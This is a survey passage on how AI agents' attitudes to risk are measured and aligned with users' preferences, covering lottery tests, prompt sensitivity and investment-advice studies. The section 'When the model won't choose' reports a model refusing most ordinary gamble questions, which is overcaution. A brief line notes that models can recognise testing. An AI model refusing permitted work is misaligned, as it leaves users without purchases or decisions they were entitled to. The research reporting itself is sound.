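These results seem to clash with those of Fish and colleagues, who found that people's lottery choices didn't predict which advice they preferred. The results probably differ because Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict more lottery choices. If so, sample choices work best when they resemble the decisions the agent will face. Clatterbuck and colleagues also advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries, because different versions of the test can rank the same people in a different order. They give the example of an agent that books travel, which could ask the user to choose between two itineraries. One has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and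 a 60% chance of taking 16. The other has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who prefers the first is cautious about travel time, which is what the agent needs to know.

### Instructions that people write for negotiating agents

People may write very different instructions even when they want the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. A seller who made no deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer who made no deal could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Participants wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. Their bonus rose with the share of the $4,000 that their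 agents won, so they all had the same goal.

The agents' results still varied at least as widely as those of people who bargained for themselves. Differences in the text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no access to this information. In notes on a talk by Imas, also titled *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that pairs of human bargainers most often split the money evenly.

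Bargaining involves risk, although the experiment did not measure attitudes to risk. An agent that holds out for a better price is more likely to end up with no deal, which paid nothing in this experiment. Two participants who both meant "get me a good price" may have had agents that took very different amounts of risk.

Instructions about an agent's style may affect its results less than specific figures do. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded on their behalf. Agents told to bargain aggressively sold goods for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices the employees had named in the interview. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of the aggressive instructions. For a spending agent,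 "don't risk more than $50 on this" is probably a better instruction than "be careful".

Short interviews also miss plain facts. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard that he already owned.

### What models assume when the user says nothing

Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick one with an extremely long layover, because the traveller never said how much a shorter wait was worth. To weigh a saving against a wait, an agent has to estimate how much money the user's time is worth.

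*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) estimated these prices for six models. The researchers told each model that it was a user's assistant and had to accept or decline offers on the user's behalf, such as a payment for waiting another hour for an appointment the user had already paid for. They varied the payment to find the sum at which the model accepted half the time.

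| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Electric shock at half the user's pain limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
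| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Across models, the highest price for an hour's wait was more than 50 times the lowest. The price also changed with the wording. When the user made the request in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek V3's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Some models turned down €1,000 for waiting no time at all, apparently because the offer looked suspicious. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may behave differently, but a developer can easily repeat the test.

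An agent that misjudges how much its user minds inconvenience can seem to have the wrong attitude to risk. Suppose it has to choose between a safe connection and a cheaper, tight one that could leave the user waiting ten hours. If it values an hour of the user's time at 20 cents, it counts that wait as a loss of only €2, so it will take the tight connection to save a few euros. Making the agent more risk-averse would hardly help, and the user has to tell it how much a lost day is worth to them.

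### Whose attitude to risk should govern

Even a perfect measurement of the user's attitude to risk would leave open whether the agent should follow it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three positions on this question, taken from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. On the deferential view, anyone who decides for another person should adopt that person's attitude to risk as far as possible. On the permissive view, they may adopt any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the required view, they must adopt the attitude set by an outside standard, such as a theory on which only risk neutrality is rational.

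An agent that acts as the user's proxy fits the deferential view, and an off-the-shelf tool fits the other two. Clatterbuck and colleagues list several compromises between these views. A developer can let the agent copy the user's attitude to risk but rule out extreme ones, or start with a default attitude and move it only part of the way towards the user's. The developer can also offer a menu of agents with fixed attitudes, or set the attitude by type of decision, so that an agent handling investments is more cautious than one booking restaurants.

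The evidence on eliciting risk preferences best supports having the agent adjust partway toward a user's answers. One answer is weak evidence of how much risk a person wants, so the agent should adjust only a little in response to it, and further if the user answers consistently about similar purchases.

The hardest case is a user who wants to take a reckless risk, for example by putting all their savings into a new crypto coin. The argument for obeying is that the money is theirs. If they understand the odds, an agent that refuses replaces their judgement with its developer's. For much the same reason, many welfare economists prefer to judge each person's welfare by that person's own risk preferences, to avoid paternalism.

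On the other side, Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe users a duty of care, which may sometimes include stopping them from making unreasonable choices. They compare this with a self-driving car whose owner wants to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. The comparison is weaker for spending, because a speeding car endangers other people, while a user who takes financial risks mostly endangers themselves. Their example of a financial adviser is closer. The adviser can't stop a client from putting everything into crypto, but doesn't have to help. Similarly, an agent that refuses to buy crypto leaves the user free to buy it themselves.

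Lara Buchak argues for caution when a person's attitude to risk is unknown, but would have the decision-maker use that attitude once it is known. How the agent learns it therefore matters a lot. A few long-shot bets in a user's account history are a poor reason to stake their savings on another. The agent has a much better reason if the user explicitly tells it to, after it has stated the odds and the possible loss.

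A user's preferences can also conflict. For example, a saver may want every investment to be safe but also want enough money at retirement. The agent can't resolve this by deferring to the saver, so it should point out the conflict and ask which preference to follow.

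## Testing a model's attitude to risk before giving it money

To find a risk mismatch, a tester needs to know both how much risk the user wants and how much the model takes. Testers can measure the model's attitude to risk without spending anything, with the kind of lotteries economists give people. Mikaelson and colleagues ran the most detailed such test on nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Chinese developers, and added older models to see how attitudes have changed.

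### From a gamble to a number

The tester first picks a gamble, here the even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing described earlier, which has an expected value of 10 tokens. The tester then has the model choose between the gamble and each sure amount on a ladder of eleven, from 5 to 15 tokens. One version of the test repeats each choice 50 times, which gives 550 answers.

Suppose a model chooses a sure 8 tokens over the gamble in 30% of tries, and a sure 9 tokens in 60%. A straight line between those two shares crosses 50% at about 8.7 tokens, where the model switches from mostly gambling to mostly taking the sure amount. That is its certainty equivalent, and its risk premium is 10 − 8.7 = 1.3 tokens. The researchers find the 50% point by fitting a smooth curve to all eleven shares instead of drawing a line between two.

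Many current models, by contrast, gamble every time when the sure amount is 9 tokens and take the sure amount every time when it is 10. Their curve crosses 50% halfway between the two, at 9.5. On this ladder, a score of 9.5 means risk-neutral, because the two options have the same expected value at 10 tokens and these models take the sure amount when the options are tied. A risk-neutral model that gambled at 10 would score 10.5.

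The ladder is also too coarse to show a slight dislike of risk. A model that would give up half a token to avoid the gamble gets the same 9.5 as one that would give up nothing. A user whose agent makes thousands of small purchases would want to know about a difference of half a token in ten, and a tester could detect it by using steps of a tenth of a token.

### Asking the same question differently

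A single ladder shows how a model answers one prompt. If the answer reflects a real attitude to risk, it should stay much the same when the prompt changes in ways that have nothing to do with the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the question in 37 ways without changing its information, for example by replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times" or adopting the tone of a drill sergeant. In 31 other versions they added a remark, such as "It is a Tuesday" or that the user's poker group will see the answer. They also swapped the order of the options, changed the format of the reply, and showed the eleven amounts together or one at a time.

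| Variation in the certainty equivalent, in tokens | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompt repeated | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Question reworded | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Sentence added | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of options swapped | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
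| Format of reply changed | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The figures measure how much the certainty equivalent varies, so a higher figure means a less stable model. The first row is a standard deviation, and the others are gaps between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. The paper describes Claude Opus 5 as much more stable than the other models, but its own numbers show the reverse. Opus 5's certainty equivalent changes by almost 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's expected value, depending only on whether the model sees the sure amounts together.

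Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar weakness in twelve models that chose between investment portfolios. When the two portfolios were identical, several models nearly always picked the one in a particular position on the list. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models favoured one of those two over the other. The models still ranked clearly different portfolios consistently, so these effects matter mainly when two options are close. Shopping agents often face such choices and may pick whichever offer the website lists first. Testers should at least ask every question with the options in both orders.

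### OpenAI's models have moved toward neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the basic ladder to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among the smaller models. The smallest GPT-5.4 was still at 7.06, while the mid-sized GPT-4.1 had already reached 10.02. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality, and their answers had become more stable.

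Given a choice between 8 tokens for certain and a gamble, GPT-4.1 would usually take the tokens and GPT-5.6 would gamble. A developer who replaces one model with the other can therefore change how much risk users bear, even if the instructions stay the same.

### Larger sums

The token gamble is small and abstract. In another experiment, the researchers used hypothetical dollars and raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. The gamble always paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and there were 41 sure amounts in between. The approximate risk premiums, as a share of expected value, were as follows. (The paper gives them with the opposite sign, so a cautious model has a negative premium there.)

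| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

At the top of the range, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for certain in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. That is about $2.4 million less than the gamble's average payout of $10 million, a risk premium of about 24%. Even the most cautious chooser could not sensibly show a premium above 50%, because the gamble always pays at least $5 million.

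Whether that is too much caution depends on the user. Most households would give up a lot of money to avoid uncertainty over $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who tests a model with a small sum, likes what it does, and then gives it the whole portfolio. The model becomes more cautious as the sums grow, and the fund misses out on millions in gains. Starting with a small budget is a sensible way to limit losses, but it doesn't show how cautious the model will be with a large one.

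The two models that seem indifferent to the size of the stakes may in fact be sensitive to it. In a separate set of plain dollar gambles, with expected values between $4 and $200, Llama 4 Maverick became more cautious as the sums rose. It would have accepted about $123 for certain in place of an even chance of $400 or nothing. Another model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, would have accepted about $65 for the same gamble, although it was neutral about risk when playing for its own tokens. Llama may have behaved differently in the first experiment because that prompt stated the gamble's expected value and asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering.

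### Whose money it is

An agent spends somebody else's money, so the tester should also tell the model who receives the winnings. Mikaelson and colleagues asked each model to choose for itself, for a human and for another AI model, estimating what the other party would prefer in the last two cases. They then repeated the human version with each token worth $10, making the gamble an even chance of $200 or nothing. The last column below adjusts the human score by the change they measured and converts the result to dollars.

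| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human | For a human, in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 | $82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 | $79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 | $84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 | $84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.50 | 9.46 | $91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 | $92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.58 | 9.50 | $94 |
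| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | $95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 | $96 |

When the tokens had no stated worth, five of the nine models (Kimi K3, Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.8 Flash) were clearly more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. People sometimes shift the same way when they choose for others. The models had to guess what a stranger would want, and most people are risk-averse, so the extra caution is reasonable. GPT-5.6 gave the same answer whoever the winnings were for and whatever they were worth.

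Opus 5 would suit the user who valued an even chance of $200 at $80. If GPT-5.6 acted for the same user, it would turn down a certain $90 for that gamble, which is worth only $80 to the user. But a risk-neutral firm would find Opus 5 too cautious, because it would usually accept a certain $85 instead of a gamble worth $100 on average.

When the recipient was an AI, attaching a consequence to the tokens also mostly made models more cautious. When the researchers told Opus 5 that its tokens would determine how many extra processor cores it received, its certainty equivalent for itself fell by about half a token. Of the 20 reliable changes across all models and consequences, 18 were toward the sure amount.

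### When the model won't choose

Mikaelson and colleagues left Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 out of the comparison because it refused so many questions. When choosing tokens for itself, it refused every time. When choosing for a human, it refused 69% of the time, though less often once the tokens stood for money. It even refused up to a third of the questions in one group of gambles that had no story attached. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered all 17,750 questions it was given.

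The paper calls these refusals extreme risk aversion, but refusing is different from choosing the sure amount, and the pattern of refusals suggests another cause. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first. A dislike of risk would not depend so heavily on the order of the options. The refusals came with a safety filter code that gave no reason, so the researchers could not investigate further.

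Why an agent refuses to choose may not matter much to its user. If it refuses to choose between two fares, it buys neither, and the price may rise before the user finds out. A tester should therefore report refusals separately. Counting them as cautious choices would make the model look suitable for a cautious user, and leaving them out would hide how often it fails to do the job.

### Are newer models just calculating?

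The researchers think newer models have become more risk-neutral and more stable because they increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and pick the higher one. Rewording the question can change a judgement, but it doesn't change the result of this calculation.

The older OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when they were shown all the sure amounts together or asked to reason before answering. Both conditions make it easier to work out and compare expected values.

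Mikaelson and colleagues then compared an older and a newer model in each of seven families. Besides token gambles, they used short scenarios, such as a choice between a reliable crop and an experimental one that may fail. They measured how far a model's answer to each scenario differed from its answer to a bare gamble with similar numbers. Context clearly changed the older models' answers in 65 of 131 usable cases and the newer models' answers in 43 of 141.

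To find out why, the researchers had two other AI models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value, along with a sample of choices that followed expected value. The older models could do the arithmetic. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that went against it, and they rarely got it wrong. But the older models more often decided that something in the scenario mattered more than the number. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. So newer models seem to give the calculation more weight, rather than being better at it.

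Buchanan and Foster's results fit this account. They made the models answer with a single letter, which left no room for written arithmetic, and all twelve were risk-averse. They measured each model's caution with a number, β, which is higher the more heavily the model penalises spread in returns. Given a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%, the least cautious model (β = 0.0031) would pick the second and the most cautious (β = 0.0114) would pick the first. But several of these models are small or date from 2024, and portfolios differ from token gambles, so the lack of written arithmetic may not explain their caution.

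Simple calculation can't explain some of the other results. A model that only maximised expected value would have no risk premium at $10 million, yet GPT-5.6's was about 8%. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse in a scenario about a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 often worked out the expected value and then argued against following it, for example because pensioners could not recover from a bad decade. However, a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produced its choice.

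Fish and colleagues suggest that the attitude to risk a model shows depends partly on the size of the gamble. They gave lotteries to 54 models and found that many treated those with $10 prizes as maths problems in which the option with the higher expected value was the correct answer. Clearer differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more. Some of the risk neutrality on the 20-token ladder may therefore arise because the question looks like a maths exercise. A tester who uses only small gambles could conclude that a model is risk-neutral when it would be cautious with a user's savings.

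A model that is risk-neutral at every stake is still a poor default for many users. Neutrality is itself an attitude to risk, and it suits a firm that books a thousand trips better than a person who books one. A neutral agent would buy the wrong ticket for the traveller with the $35 premium. If it is stable, it would repeat that mistake on every trip, whereas an erratic agent would sometimes choose the right ticket by accident.

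### What changes a model's attitude

Safety training seems to make models more cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested 50 models on five tasks, repeating each task 100 times. In one task, the model had $10 to invest in a version of the gamble that Eriksen and Kvaløy gave to people. The gamble makes a profit on average, so a risk-neutral model would invest everything. Some models did, while others invested little or nothing. Models with higher scores for ethical behaviour tended to be more risk-averse.

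That correlation could have another cause, so Ouyang and colleagues gave five models further training on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour and tested them again. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models stayed more cautious even when the prompt told them to enjoy taking risks, and some of the most heavily trained models refused to invest at all. Light or moderate training sometimes improved the models' predictions of how much companies would invest, but heavy training made the predictions too low.

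This result may be compatible with the drift toward risk neutrality, even though developers still train their models to be safe. Ouyang and colleagues changed one thing about a given model, while OpenAI changed many things between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6. Safety training may still push models toward caution while other training, perhaps on mathematics, pushes them harder toward calculation.

Developers can also train a model toward a chosen attitude to risk. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated lottery choices from formulas representing attitudes from strongly risk-averse to risk-seeking. They then trained six small open models to prefer the option that the formula ranked higher. On new two-option lotteries, the trained models agreed with their formula 85% to 98% of the time. The training mostly changed answers about financial risk and had less effect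 on questions about health or social life, which is useful in an agent that only handles money. Buchanan and Foster likewise trained one small model toward a nearly neutral attitude and toward a more cautious one, and its choices closely matched the target in both cases.

Few users can retrain a model, but they can prompt it to take more or less risk. Wang and colleagues gave models a questionnaire about financial risk, on which a higher score means more tolerance. A small Qwen model scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 when told to be aggressive, and 16 when told to be cautious. These shifts are large, but a word like "cautious" doesn't specify how cautious to be. The researchers also tried to set a precise attitude by putting up to 40 sample choices in the prompt, but this didn't improve the match with the intended attitude. Ellis and Huang had more success with 13 sample choices, probably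 largely because they used Claude Opus 4.5, which is far more capable than the models in Wang's experiment.

A persona, a description of the character the model should play, can affect a whole series of decisions. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Llama 3.3 70B play a foraging game. In each round, the agent picked one of nine locations. Locations further out offered larger rewards but a higher chance of a predator attack, which the agent had to learn from experience.

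| Persona | Average location (1 is safest) | Rounds in which a predator caught the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-averse | 3.11 | 15% |
| None | 4.26 | 24% |
| Neutral | 4.45 | 27% |
| Risky | 7.18 | 58% |

People who played the same game averaged 4.94. Okada and colleagues warn that seemingly minor changes to a persona could cause excessive risk-taking in high-stakes settings. The experiment does not quite show this, because the personas stated their attitude to risk outright. Still, a shop that gives its purchasing agent a "bold" character to make its messages livelier would do well to rerun the ladder afterwards.

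### From lotteries to spending

A model's choices in these lottery tests may not predict how an agent will spend a budget. The payoffs are hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to convince the models otherwise. People become more cautious when large payoffs are real, but nobody knows whether a model treats a real payment differently from a hypothetical one. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested.

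The gambles also cover a narrow range of risks. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and their token gambles could not leave anyone worse off. Many spending risks are unlikely but serious, such as a seller who never delivers, and an even-odds gamble shows little about how a model would handle them. Fish and colleagues did test long odds, with a choice between $30,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $10 million. Opus 5 chose the certain $30,000, and Grok 4.20 chose the gamble, which has an expected value of $100,000.

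Lottery scores also don't predict other behaviour well. Fish and colleagues had models respond to real people's dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career, and rated how risky the advice was. Across the 29 models that gave sufficiently coherent answers, lottery scores did not predict the riskiness of the advice, but scores on a questionnaire about activities such as skydiving did. Most Claude models were fairly bold on the questionnaire and cautious in the large lotteries. The lotteries might still be the better guide for an agent that handles money, but choosing lotteries and giving advice both differ from spending, and neither the lotteries nor the questionnaire has been checked against an agent's purchases.

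A tester can narrow the gap by building the ladder from the agent's actual work. For the flight, the tester would keep the $400 non-refundable ticket, the 15% chance of a change and the $500 replacement, and vary the price of the refundable ticket from $450 to $550. The agent would run with its usual instructions and tools on a copy of the booking site. A risk-neutral agent would stop buying the refundable ticket at about $475, while the traveller would want it at any price up to $510. If the agent stops at $480, its limit is $30 below the traveller's.

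## Checking how models choose investments for clients

The equivalent of the flight test for an investing agent uses descriptions of clients. The tester gives the model a person's age, income, savings and goals and asks for a portfolio, then changes one fact and asks again. The recommendation should move in the right direction if the fact is relevant, such as how soon the client needs the money, and stay the same if it is irrelevant, such as the client's ethnicity. The tester should also repeat each description unchanged to measure how much the model's recommendations ordinarily vary, because a shift means little unless it is larger than that.

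*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes a test of how GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose investments for clients. The models chose portfolios for 1,000 fictional clients who differed in nine facts. Each portfolio had 30%, 60% or 90% in shares and the rest in bonds. Each model chose five times for each client, and picked the same portfolio every time for 83% to 92% of clients, depending on the model. Stated risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the largest effects on the choice, as they should.

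The models differed in how they responded to some other facts about clients. GPT and Gemini chose safer portfolios for clients saving for education than for otherwise identical clients saving for retirement, while Claude chose riskier ones. Claude also recommended slightly more risk to women than to otherwise identical men, and Gemini recommended slightly less to non-white clients than to otherwise identical white clients. Such differences matter most in borderline cases. For one 45-year-old with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and a retirement goal thirty years away, the estimated chance of getting the riskiest portfolio was 4% with GPT, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini.

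### Advisers and models with the same clients

A model can adjust its advice correctly for each fact about a client and still recommend too little or too much risk to every client. One way to judge the overall level of risk is to compare models with professionals. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports a study in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and picked one of seven portfolios for each.

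Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients, but some newer models recommended more risk. Models also differ in their default risk level. When they fill in a standard investor questionnaire without any client information, Gemini scores as a moderate investor, Llama as more conservative and GPT as moderately aggressive.

An investor who put £100,000 into the advisers' average recommendation could expect about £230,700 after 20 years, an annual return of roughly 4.27%. With the most cautious model, the figure was about £189,100, or 18% less, an annual return of roughly 3.24%. If the model is free to use, an annual advisory fee of 1.03%, the difference between the two returns, would cancel the advisers' advantage. With a typical fee of 1%, the advisers' client could expect about £190,300, almost the same as the model's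 client, but would have taken more risk.

The amount of extra risk is unclear. King's College London reports that the models' caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, which is how much returns vary. An earlier version of the study (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025, *Financial advice behavior*) estimated that each step towards a safer portfolio lowers returns by 1.07 percentage points a year over ten years, but lowers volatility by only about 0.35 points. That estimate leaves out the fact that different investments tend to fall together. Its assumptions even make the riskier portfolios less volatile than the safer ones over a single year. In the Schwab table described earlier, the aggressive portfolio's maximum loss was about three times the conservative one's. A cautious model therefore probably protects clients more than the study suggests.

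The advisers are also an imperfect standard, because they tended to project their own preferences onto clients. The clients were fictional, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. The study measures how far models differ from advisers, which may be more or less than the gap between the risk models choose and the risk clients want.

### Why a matching average can mislead

One configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of the advisers' recommendations. Its recommendations could still be wrong for most clients, so the match alone doesn't mean the model is ready to use.

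Suppose investment portfolios are numbered from 1, the safest, to 7, the riskiest. A retired widower who lives on his savings wants portfolio 2, and a young surgeon with a secure salary wants portfolio 6. Two models give them the following advice.

| Client | Wants | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widower | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Surgeon | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both models match the average that the clients want, but recommend the wrong portfolio to each client. Model A recommends a middle portfolio to both. The surgeon gives up roughly two percentage points of expected return a year, at the study's rate of about one point per step, while the widower may have to sell shares after the market falls to pay his bills. Model B also matches the distribution, because it recommends portfolio 2 once and portfolio 6 once, but it gives each client the other's portfolio.

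A tester can catch both errors by comparing each client's recommended portfolio with the right one. The average size of the error, regardless of direction, is two steps for model A and four for model B.

The 2025 version of the study contains a milder case of model A. With no information about the adviser in its prompt, GPT-4o recommended portfolio 3.50 on average, close to the advisers' 3.68. But when the advisers' choices for two clients differed by one portfolio, GPT-4o's differed by only about half a portfolio on average. On the researchers' fitted line, GPT-4o gives about 2.6 to a client the advisers would put in portfolio 2, and about 4.8 to one they would put in portfolio 6. Judged by the advisers' choices, the first client takes too much risk and the second too little, and the two kinds of error nearly cancel in the average.

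### One answer can decide the portfolio

Other studies found models that give too much weight to one fact about a client. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a menu of 20 products. They fitted statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' facts and measured how much each fact contributed. For most of the AI models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon mattered much less and income hardly at all, although the largest GPT-5.4 model's recommendations depended more evenly on the different facts.

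A tester can't tell from a model's explanations whether it tailored its advice to the client. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found nearly uniform advice for households in 21 countries, even though the explanations mentioned local conditions. The models also failed to account for a household's balance sheet when the prompt stated it.

Relying on stated risk tolerance is more of a problem because people don't always answer the question the same way. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 which of four statements best described their willingness to take financial risks. In 41% of households, the person's choice changed. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven current models, changing only the risk answer. One description was of a 46-year-old with an income of $43,000 and $37,000 in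 savings and investments.

When the household's answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. In a related test with 100 households, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to anyone who rated their willingness to take risks at 0 out of 10, whatever their age or wealth.

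This seems to contradict the finding that models respond less than advisers to clients' circumstances. Bakshi and colleagues also cite a study by Rumpf and co-authors in which a model reacted about three times as strongly as human advisers to declared risk tolerance. The results probably differ because the tests gave the models different information. In Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study, advisers and models had to judge a client's willingness to take risks from details such as age, wealth and lifestyle. Models may follow a stated risk tolerance closely but stay near a cautious, moderate level of risk when they have to infer the client's tolerance themselves.

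Statisticians have a standard way to decide how far to trust an unreliable answer. Number the four statements from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). The best estimate of the client's attitude lies between the answer and what the client's other facts predict:

estimate = prediction + *λ* × (answer − prediction)

The weight *λ* is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33, where 0.47 is the correlation between people's two answers and 0.21 is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. If similar people typically answer 2 and this client answers 3, the estimate is 2.33, so the advice should move about a third as far as it would for a perfectly reliable answer.

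By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. The calculation assumes that models treat an answer described as very reliable as if it were perfectly reliable. It also counts every changed answer as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and must have changed some people's minds. With a much higher reliability of 0.8, six of the models still overreacted by 30% to 50%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about right.

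Telling the models that a client's answer about risk is unreliable reduced the swings, but it also raised the share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all financial risk. That may correct a careless answer, but it overrides the wishes of clients who meant what they said.

Asking the client about a changed answer worked better. In a scripted test, each client gave an answer one level away from their previous one. Without a follow-up question, the model's advice moved by 33.5 points on average. When the model asked and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the model still adjusted its advice fully. Real clients will often reply less clearly than the scripted ones did.

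An agent that manages an account for years also has to respond when the client's circumstances or the markets change. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of people to write their own requests for advice, then simulated the lifetime effects of following GPT-5.2's replies. The advice would have moved people towards what economic theory recommends: diversified stock funds, fewer shares as they age and larger savings. But MIT Sloan reports that the models adjusted less well to shocks such as unemployment and let portfolios drift. If a client starts with $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds and the shares double in value, shares rise from 60% to 75% of the portfolio, which exposes the client to more risk without anyone having decided on it.

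### A cautious portfolio can still be concentrated

In *Biased echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann found that advice from language models exposes private investors to more risk, which looks like the opposite of King's College London's later conclusion. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for someone aged 15, 30 or 50 with a low, medium or high willingness to take risks. Compared with a global share fund, the models' portfolios leaned more towards American companies, particular sectors, recent trends and actively managed investments, and had higher fees.

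The models date from around 2023, and newer ones may choose better. Winder and colleagues described small investors in a sentence or two, while the advisers' study used detailed profiles of wealthy people. The main difference, though, is that the advisers' study measured only how much risk a model chose, because it offered seven ready-made portfolios, while Winder and colleagues let the models name their own investments and examined what was in the portfolio. A model that kept 70% of a client's money in cash and put the rest into three American technology companies would look cautious in the advisers' study but risky in the one by Winder and colleagues.

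Both results matter for an agent with a brokerage account. A cautious client needs a suitable share of their money in safe assets, and every client needs protection from risks that don't raise expected return, such as having most of their money in a few companies. High fees are a separate problem because they are a certain cost rather than a risk.

### Cues that should not matter

Details about the adviser shouldn't affect the client's portfolio. But when Baeckström and Matkovskyy added a human adviser's personal details to the prompt, GPT-4o's average recommendation fell from 3.50 to 2.81, and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite's rose from 2.53 to 3.02. The prompt included an instruction to disregard any bias from this background.

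Pictures can have a similar effect. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), eight GPT models chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The models had to work out from past payments which kind they had. The stock has a higher expected value than the bond only when it is more than 80% likely to be good.

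Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described what the picture brought to mind, such as a successful marriage proposal or a team's defeat. Although the instructions stated that the picture was unrelated to the investment, the models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. Their estimates of the chance that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct figure.

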